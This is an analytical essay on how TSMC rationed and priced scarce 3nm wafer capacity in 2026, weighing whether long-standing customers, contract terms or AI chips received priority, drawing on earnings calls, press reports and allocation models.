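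A supplier gains nothing from turn-and-earn when capacity is so tight that it sells everything anyway, and this is the result most relevant to 3nm. By this reasoning, TSMC could not have increased its 3nm sales in 2026 by favouring long-standing customers. Favouring them would benefit TSMC later if customers concluded that buying steadily through the next slump would protect them in the next shortage. If customers already believed this in 2023, TSMC would have benefited then too.

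Turn-and-earn can shut out newcomers. As Cachon and Lariviere write, "you cannot sell if you do not have", and a dealer who doesn't sell receives no cars. They mention a Dodge dealer that sold 4,000 trucks a year in Kellogg, Idaho, a town of 3,000 people, while a dealer in Boise received about 720 vehicles. The Kellogg dealer kept its large allocation by cutting prices and attracting buyers from far away. In *Capacity Allocation over a Long Horizon*, Lu and Lariviere (2012) extended the model to many periods and found that a dealer can take the lead but lose it in a period of extremely low demand.

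### How a foundry differs from the models

TSMC's customers have a stronger motive to inflate their orders than the dealers in the model, because many of them compete directly and a wafer that goes to AMD is unavailable to Nvidia. But inflated orders are also riskier for them. A dealer with too many cars can sell them at a discount, while a chip designer can't pass surplus wafers to another company, because they are made to its own design. Exaggerating a forecast two years ahead costs little, but a firm order for unneeded wafers can be very expensive.

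TSMC also knows more about its customers than the suppliers in these models do. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said the company was checking the progress of AI data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. These checks should expose some inflated orders for accelerators, which can't be used without a building and a power supply, but they would work less well for phone processors.

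The models leave out bargaining almost entirely. They mostly assume that buyers are similar, know the allocation rule and pay the same price. But TSMC does not publish its rule, its customers range from Apple to start-ups, and it negotiates prices with them. A very large customer can press for a better allocation and threaten to take later products to Samsung or Intel. The research is therefore a good guide to what TSMC and its customers had reason to do, but it cannot show who received wafers in 2026.

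### What TSMC charged

Rationing makes sense only if something keeps the price from rising. Cachon and Lariviere point out that a supplier free to adjust its price would never let demand exceed capacity, because it could charge more and still sell everything. The length of the 3nm shortage is therefore evidence that TSMC charged less than it could have.

Memory chips were also scarce in 2026. Wei told shareholders on 4 June that TSMC would not impose sudden 400% price increases as memory makers had, although he envied their 80% gross margins (the share of revenue left after production costs), according to KrASIA's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* (2026), a republished Nikkei Asia article. He considered customers' trust more important, and he warned that rising component prices could hurt consumer electronics. According to the headline of Morales's report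 on the meeting, Wei promised stable prices with no increases, but the words that KrASIA quotes rule out only sudden, very large ones.

Wei gave a fuller answer in July, when a JPMorgan analyst suggested that the memory makers' profits gave TSMC more room to charge for its own value. Wei replied that customers could not survive prices four or five times as high and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He said TSMC needed a margin large enough to pay for its expansion. Limiting price increases also serves TSMC's own interest, since a customer that goes bankrupt or moves to Samsung will not buy TSMC's wafers when the shortage ends.

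But the comparison with memory makers makes TSMC look more restrained than it was. Its gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. To match the 86% margin that Wei attributed to a memory company in July, TSMC would have had to charge about 2.3 times as much, with costs unchanged. Wei ruled out a fourfold or fivefold increase, but that still left room for any rise TSMC was likely to consider.

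According to TechNode's supply-chain sources, TSMC planned another 3nm price increase of up to 15% in the second half of 2026. In June, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) put the increase at 5–10% for advanced nodes in general, which brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Both accounts rest on unconfirmed reports, and many customers may have paid less than the 15% maximum.

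The price increases planned for 2027 received much more coverage, but most of it traces back to one Nikkei report. On 21 July, TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* (2026) attributed the 10% figure to Nikkei Asia's sources. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) and Park's *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (2026) reported the same figure and also relied on Nikkei. TechNews wrote that TSMC had finished negotiating, but Park wrote that talks were continuing. Both attributed the increase to the rising cost of materials, machines and overseas factories, and wrote that it would vary by customer and product.

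TSMC denied that it was exploiting the shortage. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, quoted a spokesperson who called the decision "not opportunistic". The company told Park that it does not comment on pricing, but its prices reflect long-term value to customers rather than short-term market conditions. The planned increase on older nodes gives the denial some support, because Wei had said in July that demand for many of them was not especially strong, and TSMC has no reason to ration wafers that are not scarce.

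Higher prices probably did very little to reduce orders in 2026, and the shortage continued. If demand for advanced wafers was 30–50% above supply, as analysts assumed in July, customers would have had to cut their orders by 23–33% to close the gap. A 15% price increase was unlikely to achieve that, particularly among AI companies that were turning away business for lack of chips. Wafers are also only part of the cost of an accelerator, so the price of the finished product would rise by less than 15%.

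TSMC's higher margin doesn't change this conclusion, because a foundry that sells everything it can make becomes more profitable even at constant prices. If its costs had stayed the same, TSMC would have needed to raise prices by about 25% to lift its margin from 59.5% to 67.7%. But it attributed the latest part of the increase to lower costs and fuller factories. In July, it expected the margin to slip to 65–67% in the third quarter as 2nm production grew.

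Any customers who dropped out because of price were probably makers of cheaper consumer products. Wei said in July that higher component prices were already hurting the price-sensitive part of the market. A phone-chip designer with a thin profit margin might give up wafers over a price increase that Nvidia could easily afford. Customers would most likely drop the chips worth least per wafer.

Price may have a larger role in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reported that customers wanting more capacity for high-performance computing (the category that includes AI chips) than they had originally requested would pay 10–15% on top of the general increase. Unlike the general increase, this surcharge would apply only to the extra wafers, so customers would weigh it when deciding whether to order more. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices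 may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of higher foundry prices, and that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance. Advance payment would discourage inflated orders even at the same price, but it would favour companies with plenty of cash.

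## The view that long-standing customers come first

TSMC has commercial reasons to favour what Wccftech's headline calls "loyal" customers. It has to build capacity years ahead, so a customer that has forecast its needs accurately, or has put down money, is worth more to it than one that arrives during a boom with a large order.

### Why a foundry might reward old customers

Suppose two customers each forecast that they will need 10,000 wafers a month in three years. The first has always ordered within 5% of its forecast, while the second is as likely to want 5,000 wafers as 15,000. If the foundry builds capacity for 10,000 wafers a month for each, the first customer will leave capacity for at most 500 unused. The second may leave capacity for 5,000 unused, which at $20,000 a wafer means $100 million a month in lost sales, or it may want 5,000 more than the foundry can make. Because their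 forecasts are identical, the foundry can tell the two customers apart only by its past experience with them, and it has none with a new customer.

A customer can also take on part of the foundry's potential loss from a collapse in demand by paying a deposit or signing an order it can't cancel. With enough of these commitments, a foundry can build more capacity than it would risk building without them.

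Orders in a slump are especially valuable to the foundry because it has nobody else to sell the wafers to. It can reward the customers who place them with priority in the next shortage, as car makers do with dealers under turn-and-earn.

Each new node also needs a first customer. Many early chips are faulty, and engineers learn to fix the process by running large numbers of wafers through it. The first customer puts up with the early problems, and every later customer benefits from what the engineers learned. If TSMC then gave that customer's capacity to latecomers, fewer companies would volunteer to go first on the next node.

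All this gives TSMC good reason to reward long-standing customers, but it could do so with lower prices, more help from its engineers or early access to the next node, rather than extra wafers in a shortage. It is therefore plausible that TSMC gave these customers priority in 2026, but these reasons don't show that it did.

### Apple and the cost of new nodes

Apple is the best example of a customer that made TSMC's expansion possible. *Apple-TSMC*, a SemiAnalysis study (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), traces the relationship to a dinner at which Apple's Jeff Williams asked TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, to build a large amount of 20nm capacity. TSMC had been shifting its focus to 16nm, and Apple wanted so much 20nm capacity that it suggested TSMC cut its dividend to pay for the fabs. In 2013 Chang committed $10 billion, and TSMC borrowed to finance it. Chang later said that he "bet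 the company" but didn't think he would lose.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, about a fifth of TSMC's revenue. Apple has bought more than half of the early output of every new node since 20nm, and in some cases nearly all of it. TSMC's capital spending averaged $2.4 billion a year from 2005 to 2009, before Apple was a customer, and totalled $98 billion from 2019 to 2022.

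On this account, Apple promised TSMC orders large enough to justify the first fabs, but did not lend it the money to build them. At later nodes, Apple bought the wafers on which TSMC's engineers learned. It also paid directly for some development, including a packaging method for phone chips in 2016. TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance, which gave its planners a confidence that Kundojjala and colleagues compare to a utility company's.

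They also track Apple's purchase obligations, the sums it has promised to manufacturers. These grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022 and then fell to $56.2 billion in 2025. The figures cover all of Apple's manufacturing suppliers, so they are a poor measure of its commitment to TSMC. The 2010 figure predates TSMC's first iPhone processor by four years.

Apple was not always loyal to TSMC. In 2015, soon after TSMC had built the 20nm capacity, Apple gave Samsung more than 60% of the work on its next phone processor and TSMC the rest. TSMC's managers were shocked and sped up their 10nm process to win Apple back.

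By the early 2020s Apple could hardly leave TSMC. Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of moving its chips elsewhere at $2–5 billion for redesign and testing alone. They also estimate that 30–40% of the chips on Samsung's 3nm wafers worked, compared with more than 80% on TSMC's. This slightly weakens the case that TSMC favoured Apple, because a supplier has less need to reward a customer that is unlikely to switch. Apple still had some leverage, since it might hold back from being first on the next node. But its own shortage of chips in 2026 suggests that any priority it had was limited.

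### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

Nvidia has bought from TSMC since the late 1990s, far longer than Apple. For most of that time it could not have financed a node as Apple did, but the AI boom has changed that. Kundojjala and colleagues say two companies, Apple and Nvidia, can now pay for TSMC's future expansion. They expect Nvidia to use more 3nm wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027.

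Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity grew nearly eightfold in a year:

| End of quarter | Supply commitments, US$ billion |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 |
| April 2026 | 119 |
| October 2026 | 390 |

The first two figures come from a Fortune (2026) story on the results, the third from Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026), and the last from Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, Schilling's German report on the same results, also describes the $390 billion as supply commitments.

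These sums include commitments to suppliers other than TSMC. Nvidia's April filing gives one total for all its suppliers, and in August a Tom's Hardware headline put memory commitments alone at $160 billion (*Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). At TSMC's third-quarter rate, $390 billion is about two years of its total revenue. Nvidia can also cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements until it places firm orders.

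DigiTimes described TSMC's priorities in March 2026, when Nvidia's latest published total was $95.2 billion. Commitments made after that can't explain how TSMC had already divided its capacity, and Nvidia may have made some of them because of the shortage. But a month before the DigiTimes article, Nvidia wrote in its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* that it had already secured enough inventory and capacity to last beyond the next several quarters.

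Such promises can be expensive. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, an AI chip Nvidia sold in China. Demand for the H20 fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it no longer needed. A small designer could not survive a loss like that, so it could not credibly make the same promise.

Nvidia paid much less of the money in advance. In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, Nvidia warns investors that it may place orders it can't cancel, pay premiums and provide deposits to secure capacity. According to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a third-party summary of a filing, Nvidia had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements at that date. That was about 7% of its commitments at the time. Nvidia (2026) reported that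 prepaid expenses and other assets used another $6.5 billion of cash in the first half of the next fiscal year, but that category can include much besides payments to suppliers.

TSMC's terms with Nvidia are not public, but Nvidia's agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chips sit, gives some idea of what a customer can secure by making commitments. In November 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level, with production starting in the second half of 2027. The announcement also lists TSMC among the partners with which Nvidia is expanding capacity. A similar agreement with TSMC would reserve wafers for Nvidia because it had contracted to pay for them, regardless of how long it had been a customer.

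### Jensen Huang's requests for wafers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked TSMC for more capacity often and in public. In January 2024 he had dinner with Wei and Chang in Taipei to discuss the supply of AI chips (Fortune, 2024). In November 2025 he attended TSMC's annual sports day and confirmed that he had asked for more wafers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang asks TSMC for More Wafers*. He was also gracious, saying "No TSMC, no Nvidia," as quoted in Barchart's *Why Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Meeting With Taiwan Semi Is a Big Deal*.

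Nvidia's CEO may have got much of the extra capacity he wanted. TechNode's *NVIDIA CEO visits Taiwan to secure additional AI chip orders* (2025) reported that TSMC had decided to raise 3nm output at part of Fab 18 from 100,000 to 160,000 wafers a month, with more than 35,000 of the extra wafers reserved for Nvidia, which would be nearly 60% of the increase. TechNode took this second-hand from the Chinese site Icsmart, although the 160,000 total fits TechNode's later estimate for the second quarter of 2026.

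Huang met Wei and other TSMC executives in Taiwan over a weekend at the end of January 2026 to discuss allocation, according to iClarified's *TSMC Enters 'Combat Readiness Mode' as 2nm Capacity Fills Up* (2026). The article draws partly on Taiwan's Commercial Times and is mostly about 2nm, so it is thin evidence of a bargain over 3nm. After a banquet with his suppliers that weekend, Huang told reporters that TSMC would have to work very hard this year because he needs "a lot of wafers", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *TSMC needs to work very hard this year* (2026). He added that Nvidia's demand alone could force TSMC to more than double its capacity within a decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'*.

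Few customers can get an evening with Wei, but such access does not guarantee wafers. Early in 2026, Qianer Liu reported in The Information's *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* that Nvidia and Broadcom had each asked for more capacity and that TSMC had told them it could not give them as much as they wanted. She cited two people with direct knowledge of the discussions. If TSMC had put Nvidia strictly first, it would have filled Nvidia's whole order and cut only other customers' orders. At most, then, Nvidia got a larger share of its order than others did.

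The problem continued into August, when Nvidia told investors on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts pointed to its revenue doubling in the next fiscal year, but that its supply allowed growth of only about 70%. Nvidia would therefore sell roughly 15% less than it could with enough supply. Memory was also short, so TSMC does not account for the whole gap.

### Intel's lost discount

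If good relations with TSMC help a customer, bad relations should hurt it, and the clearest reported case is Intel's. In a Reuters investigation reprinted by the Taipei Times (2024), four people with knowledge of the agreement said that TSMC had offered Intel about 40% off 3nm wafers priced at $23,000.

Pat Gelsinger became Intel's chief executive in early 2021. That May he warned against keeping all one's eggs "in the basket of a Taiwan fab", and in December he said, "Taiwan is not a stable place." Chang called him "a bit rude". According to the sources, TSMC privately told Intel that it would no longer honour the discount. That would have raised Intel's price by two-thirds, from about $13,800 a wafer to $23,000.

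Intel told Reuters that TSMC was an important partner and that they had a "healthy business relationship today". TSMC said Intel was an important customer. In these replies, neither company denied that TSMC withdrew the discount, though Intel did object in general terms to the article's use of rumours and leaked material.

The story is believable, but Gelsinger's remarks may not be the whole explanation. In March 2021, two months before his first remarks, he had announced that Intel would build two factories in Arizona as part of a plan to make chips for other companies. Intel was about to compete with TSMC for customers, so TSMC had an obvious reason to stop selling it cheap wafers.

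The episode also concerns price, and Intel still received 3nm wafers. Reuters found that in 2023 Intel had secured far too little supply from TSMC to sell $1 billion of AI chips, the figure Gelsinger was giving investors. But Intel's own teams thought they could sell $500 million at most, so the more likely explanation is that Intel had not ordered more.

Apple arguably treated TSMC worse in 2015, when it gave most of a major order to Samsung, and TSMC responded by working harder to please Apple. TSMC's different responses probably depended more on how much each customer mattered to its future than on how loyal that customer had been.

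### What "loyal" could mean

Apple and Nvidia would do well under several different rules, and most of them have little to do with loyalty:

| "Loyal" could mean | How Apple and Nvidia fit | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Many years as a customer | Nvidia since the late 1990s, Apple only since 2014 | Small, old customers get more of their orders than large, new ones |
| Never using a rival | Both have used Samsung | Customers lose wafers after ordering elsewhere |
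| Size | Among TSMC's very largest customers | Small customers do equally badly, whether old or new |
| Booking early | Both plan years ahead | Orders booked at the same time get the same treatment |
| Paying in advance | Both have the cash | A newcomer with an equal deposit gets an equal share |
| Joint development | Apple helps TSMC write its design rules | Priority only on processes the customer helped develop |

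Only the first two are loyalty in the ordinary sense, and neither Apple nor Nvidia has consistently shown both. Apple split its order in 2015, and Nvidia had Samsung make most of its gaming chips in 2020. The other four are normal commercial terms that TSMC could offer to anyone. Holding capacity for customers who reserved it isn't favouritism, even if the same customers always reserve first.

Joint development is the hardest to separate from favouritism. Wccftech attributed Nvidia's exclusive access to A16, a later TSMC process, to the companies' close relations. But Kundojjala and colleagues describe A16 as a process designed for high-performance computing that will not be used for phone chips. Nvidia may be first because the process suits its products, although TSMC chose to design it that way.

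Fab 18 served 45 customers in 2025, up from four in 2020. That would be enough to test whether long-standing customers come first if TSMC published their orders and deliveries, but it doesn't. The most useful evidence is therefore how TSMC allocated capacity that nobody had booked, such as wafers from converted 5nm machines, because early booking can't explain who gets those. Nvidia's reported 35,000 wafers might be an example, but Nvidia was also very large, rich and pressing hard for more wafers, so we can't tell whether its long relationship with TSMC mattered more than its size or money.

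A better comparison would be between an old customer with modest orders and a new one that wants the same number of wafers, offers the same deposit and makes similar products. If their products differed, TSMC might be choosing by type of chip. Chiam and colleagues wrote that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. If they are right, long relationships with TSMC did little to help designers of phone chips get capacity.

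### A newcomer with money

TSMC's choice between these rules would matter a great deal to a start-up with a good chip design and a billion dollars. If TSMC puts long-standing customers first, the start-up's money is nearly useless in a shortage. If TSMC rewards early booking and deposits, the start-up is too late for current capacity but could sign now for space in the fabs that open in 2027 and 2028, provided it could survive until then.

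A start-up could also order through a company that TSMC already knows, as Google does. The Information reported that Google's TPUs reach TSMC as orders from Broadcom. The intermediary would take a share of the profit and would have to find the wafers within its own allocation, which in Broadcom's case was already too small. But if TSMC gives weight to a customer's record, the start-up would benefit from the intermediary's.

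The new fabs should be a fairer test of the loyalty view than 2026 was, because newcomers will have had a chance to book early and pay deposits by the time the fabs open. If newcomers still receive a smaller share of their orders than old customers who booked at the same time, on the same terms and for similar chips, the difference will be much harder to explain by ordinary commercial reasons.

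## TSMC's view that it has no favourites

TSMC's public position on favouritism comes from a single sentence on its first-quarter earnings call on 16 April 2026, when Wei said that although capacity was tight, "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". He did not say how TSMC decided who got capacity, but his remarks about planning over the rest of the year give a fair idea.

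### The denial of April 2026

The sentence was in Wei's prepared remarks, so TSMC had decided beforehand to include it. Wei said it at the end of the passage on 3nm, after listing the new fabs and the conversion of 5nm machines and promising as much support as possible to "all our customers across all platforms". Platforms are TSMC's name for the markets it sells to, such as smartphones, cars and high-performance computing. Eight analysts then asked questions, mostly about spending, margins, packaging and competitors, and none of them brought up favouritism.

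DigiTimes put Wei's sentence in a headline, and Chen's article presented it as a denial of favouritism over tight capacity in the first quarter. Three weeks earlier, DigiTimes had reported that core customers were getting priority, so its readers would naturally take the sentence as a reply. They may well be right, because the timing fits and companies seldom deny something unless someone has alleged it.

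But Wei did not mention any press report, and neither the headline nor the opening of Chen's article refers to the March report. TSMC had another reason to reassure its customers. On the same call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that customers such as Tesla had taken work to competitors mainly because TSMC was short of capacity. Customers have even more reason to leave if they believe others will always be served first.

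Wei did not repeat the sentence on the next two calls. On TSMC's July call, he described the 3nm measures again in almost the same words but ended with the promise to support all customers. In October, according to Zhang's transcript, he ended his prepared remarks on 3nm by saying that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others. The omission probably means little, because a company that has answered an accusation once has no reason to keep reminding investors of it, and Wei did not withdraw the denial in his later remarks.

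Wei returned to the subject in Arizona on 4 December, when he joked that he had no wafers left. He called Apple, AMD and Nvidia good friends and asked what the others would do if he gave all the capacity to one customer, according to *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能* (2026), roughly "tech giants scramble for wafer capacity", on the Taiwanese site Yam News. The quotation is third-hand, since Yam News took it from South Korea's Chosun Daily, which took it from Taiwan's Economic Daily News. It is also a weaker claim than the one in April, because TSMC could refuse to give Nvidia everything and still give it more than a fair share.

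### Planning from customers' plans

In July, Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a process and the products for it, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production. Customers work with TSMC for much of that time, so when it plans capacity, it has a good idea several years ahead of what they intend to make and when. Wei repeated a customer's remark that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk at 7-Eleven, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can try the next shop.

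This starts well before production. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14, the generation after 2nm, in 2028, but by July 2026 customers were already sending it finished A14 designs, ahead of schedule. According to Zhang, Wei said in October that more customers were taking part in A14's development than had in 2nm's at the same stage.

TSMC estimates demand both "bottom-up" and "top-down", terms that Wei did not explain in detail. Usually, a bottom-up estimate adds up what each customer expects to need for each product. A top-down estimate starts from the whole market, such as the number of AI data centres that cloud companies can pay for and supply with power, and works back to the number of wafers needed. If the bottom-up figure is much higher, some customers are counting on sales they will not get.

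Customers' forecasts can add up to a wrong total even if nobody inflates them, and Wei evidently thinks this is common. He told analysts that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that all these truths put together were "not a truth". He put this down to ambition, since a chief executive's job is to be aggressive. Customers may also inflate their forecasts to get a bigger share of scarce wafers.

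Suppose a cloud company will buy 900,000 accelerators, and three chip designers each have good reason to expect half the order, so each honestly forecasts sales of 450,000. TSMC then has forecasts for 1.35 million accelerators, although the cloud company will buy only 900,000.

TSMC could correct this by cutting every forecast by a third, to 300,000. Or it could accept the forecast of the designer it trusts most and halve the other two, which gives 450,000, 225,000 and 225,000. The total is 900,000 either way, so TSMC would build the same amount of capacity. But if it later shares out wafers according to these figures, the trusted designer gets 50% more under the second method than under the first.

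Wei has not said which method is closer to TSMC's. He was explaining how the company decides how much to build, and he admitted that its judgement might be wrong. Still, TSMC can't reduce the total of its customers' forecasts without judging, at least implicitly, whose forecasts to believe.

### Checks on data centres

TSMC also asks the cloud companies that buy from its customers about demand. In April, Wei said that it had double-checked with them and that their outlook was very positive. Their answers are useful but hardly independent evidence, because a cloud company that wants more chips has no reason to sound doubtful.

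In July, Wei said that TSMC also checked the data centres' buildings and racks so that its chips would not sit in storage. By October the company had sent its own teams to look at construction and power supply in the United States, and Wei said that the cloud companies were well prepared.

TSMC also considers the cloud companies' capital spending and finances, according to Park's (2026) report on the October call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (roughly "TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand"). After allowing for all these limits, TSMC still estimated that demand exceeded supply and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. So even if some customers were asking for too much, their optimism did not fully explain the shortage.

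These checks are the most impartial part of the process, because whether a building has electricity doesn't depend on who designed the chips that will go inside. But they can still suit some customers better than others. A designer that sells to a large cloud company can point to finished halls and signed power contracts, while a start-up may be selling to a data-centre company that is still trying to borrow the money to build.

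It is less clear whether the checks affect who gets wafers or only how much TSMC builds. In October, Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC would adjust its allocation if a lack of power, money or components prevented data centres from using its chips. The response Park reports covers planning for total capacity but not which customers would get fewer wafers. Wei's remark about storage suggests the checks could affect deliveries too, since sending scarce chips to an unfinished building would waste them.

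### Balancing processors and accelerators

Wei came closest to describing allocation itself in July, when Chen asked him how growth would compare between different kinds of AI chip. Wei replied that all of them used the same leading-edge technologies at TSMC, and that the company was working with customers to "allocate the wafer" to balance CPUs, GPUs and XPUs. A CPU is a general-purpose processor, a GPU is the kind of accelerator Nvidia sells, and XPU is a loose term for other accelerators, including those cloud companies design for themselves.

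There is a good technical reason for this. Suppose a type of AI server needs one processor for every two accelerators. If the foundry makes 1,000 accelerators but only 300 processors, 400 of the accelerators can't be used until it makes more processors. It could get more working servers from the same wafers by making fewer accelerators and more processors.

Wei could have meant two things. Nvidia designs both Vera processors and Rubin accelerators, so TSMC could help it find the right mix within its own allocation without taking wafers from other customers. Or TSMC could be balancing supply across the whole market, in which case extra wafers for AMD's server processors might leave fewer for Nvidia's or Google's accelerators. Wei's answer fits either reading, although he was replying to a question about the whole market.

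If TSMC does balance the whole market, it has to decide how many processors AI data centres need without having all the information. In April, Wei said TSMC could not tell processors for AI servers from those for conventional ones. Wafers that it moved to processors to meet AI demand could therefore end up in ordinary servers, while accelerator companies went short.

Customers might accept such a balance, and it might well produce more useful computing than filling the same share of every order. But TSMC would still be choosing between customers, because they sell different mixes of chips.

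### Large customers and new ones

In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked about the risk of relying on a few buyers, as he thought TSMC was becoming more dependent on its five largest customers than ever before. Wei said he was happy to see customers grow and was not worried about concentration. He disputed that big customers were simply getting bigger, because there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry".

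He gave no figures, and both men could be right, because new companies can grow quickly at TSMC even as its largest customers take a larger share of output. Suppose the five largest customers bought 60 of 100 wafers, and output then rose to 140, of which they bought 90. Everyone else would get 50 wafers instead of 40, an increase of a quarter, but the share of the top five would rise from 60% to 64%.

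Some new AI companies order their chips through an existing TSMC customer. Yam News reports that Broadcom has risen into TSMC's top three customers within three years, mainly by designing chips for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, but their orders go through Broadcom, which was already in the queue for 3nm in 2022, so their growth makes an existing large customer larger. Broadcom's rise does show that the ranking of customers can change, which would be surprising if TSMC simply repeated last year's allocation.

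Fontanelli also asked whether TSMC would invest in the companies that buy its customers' chips, as some of its customers were doing. Wei said TSMC had made no such arrangements so far. This supports his denial a little, because a foundry with a stake in one AI company would have a financial reason to send wafers to that company's supplier.

### Intention and outcome

Favouritism can mean that TSMC gives a customer wafers because of who that customer is or, more loosely, that some customers regularly do better than others. Wei's sentence is most naturally read as denying the first, whereas the chip designers who spoke to DigiTimes in March mostly knew how the wafers were shared out rather than TSMC's reasons.

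TSMC's best reply to its critics is that it can't fill every order, and that keeping to agreed plans is fairer than the alternatives. Suppose a company designed a chip for 3nm in 2023 and has counted on 1,000 wafers a month since then. If TSMC gave half of them to a start-up that asked for capacity in 2026, the existing customer could reasonably complain of favouritism.

TSMC also has a commercial interest in being fair, because customers who compete with each other all show it their future products. Wei counts their trust as one of the three fundamentals of the business, along with technology and manufacturing. In April he said that Intel and Tesla were TSMC's customers, although he also regarded them as competitors. The Information reported that TSMC had refused Nvidia and Broadcom some of the extra capacity they wanted. This also fits Wei's account, since an outright favourite would presumably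 have got it.

This makes the denial believable, though not certain, as a statement of TSMC's intentions. The need to keep customers' trust restrains TSMC less when they have nowhere else to go, and the company seems well aware of its position. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, supply-chain sources thought the October call showed TSMC asserting its bargaining power more explicitly. If the reports about Intel's lost discount are right, TSMC has also punished a customer before, at least on price.

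Giving priority to plans made years ago favours the companies that were there to make them, even if TSMC applies the rule impartially. A start-up founded in 2024 could not have joined the queue for 3nm in 2022, so it would be last in line.

On this reading, Wei and DigiTimes's sources don't really contradict each other, because core customers got priority by planning early. Only the capacity that nobody had booked remains in dispute, and TSMC has not explained how it shares that out.

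The "pick-and-choose" part of Wei's denial is weaker than the part about favourites. TSMC decides how far to believe its customers' forecasts, and by Wei's own account it helps decide the balance between processors and accelerators. It can hardly do either without choosing, even if it may not be favouring any customer.

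## The view that AI chips come first, whoever orders them

TSMC may instead have ranked orders by type of chip, giving AI accelerators wafers before phone processors regardless of how long each customer had been buying. SemiAnalysis made this argument on 12 March 2026. Chiam and colleagues called TSMC a "kingmaker" among customers competing for 3nm, and wrote that companies supplying AI infrastructure were getting clear priority over consumer electronics.

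### Why TSMC might prefer AI chips

Chiam and colleagues argue that accelerators sell for more because they use larger chips and more complex packaging. But a foundry short of wafers should care about what it earns per wafer, and larger chips don't raise that by themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's public model of AI chip supply, estimates that a 3nm wafer costs $17,000 to $22,000, most likely about $20,000. At that price, TSMC gets the same $20,000 whether the wafer is cut into 640 phone processors at about $31 each or 65 large AI chips at about $308 each.

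Packaging adds to what TSMC earns from each 3nm wafer of AI chips. Kundojjala and colleagues give two figures for TSMC's CoWoS revenue in 2025, $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS capacity over roughly the same period at about 600,000 wafers, which implies revenue of $14,000 to $16,000 per packaged wafer. A package holds memory as well as processors, so the accelerators from one 3nm wafer probably fill at least one packaging wafer. Packaging could therefore add 70% or more to the price of the 3nm wafer. The advantage over phone chips is somewhat smaller than that, because Apple also buys packaging from TSMC, worth more than $3.5 billion in 2025.

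TSMC may also earn more on the wafer itself. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast a day after the article appeared that TSMC's margins were higher on AI and other high-performance chips than on mobile chips. He said this was because TSMC had a bigger lead over competitors in high-performance chips. TSMC doesn't publish prices by customer, so outsiders can't check this.

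The other reasons for putting AI chips first concern future business. AI was by far the main source of TSMC's growth, and AI labs had committed to buying computing power several years ahead, so TSMC could anticipate demand. The phone and PC markets were saturated, so manufacturers were not selling many more devices, and they had less room to put more advanced silicon into each one.

TSMC could sell every 3nm wafer it made in 2026, so none of this could raise its 3nm sales much that year. It matters for later years, because an AI company that can't get wafers might take its next design to Samsung or Intel. The argument that TSMC can see AI orders far in advance is weaker, since it also knew Apple's orders three years ahead. That argument gives TSMC a reason to favor Nvidia over a small designer of phone chips, but not over Apple.

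Patel also said TSMC preferred making Amazon's and AMD's general-purpose processors to making their AI accelerators, which fits badly with the view that AI chips come first. He said TSMC was "much more excited" to supply wafers for Amazon's Graviton processor than for its Trainium accelerator. In his view, a cautious manufacturer supplies the steadier, slower-growing market first and gives the remaining capacity to the fast-growing one.

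That is nearly the opposite of the argument from growth. The two are compatible if TSMC values steady growth most, since phones offer little growth and growth in accelerators might not be steady. But then server processors would come first, accelerators second and phones last.

### AI's share of 3nm output

In the model behind the article, AI takes just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include accelerators, the host processors that work alongside them and the network chips that connect them. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reported the 86% as accelerators alone, which overstates their share. TSMC itself can't tell which server processors will go into AI data centres, so SemiAnalysis must be estimating how many do.

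These estimates come from a private model, whose detailed results SemiAnalysis sells to chip companies and investors. Epoch AI's public model provides a partial check. It divides TSMC's reported 3nm revenue by an estimated wafer price to get 1.28 million wafers for 2025, close enough to SemiAnalysis's 1.19 million to make that total believable. The comparison doesn't test AI's share of the total, because TSMC doesn't report which chips its 3nm wafers are used to make.

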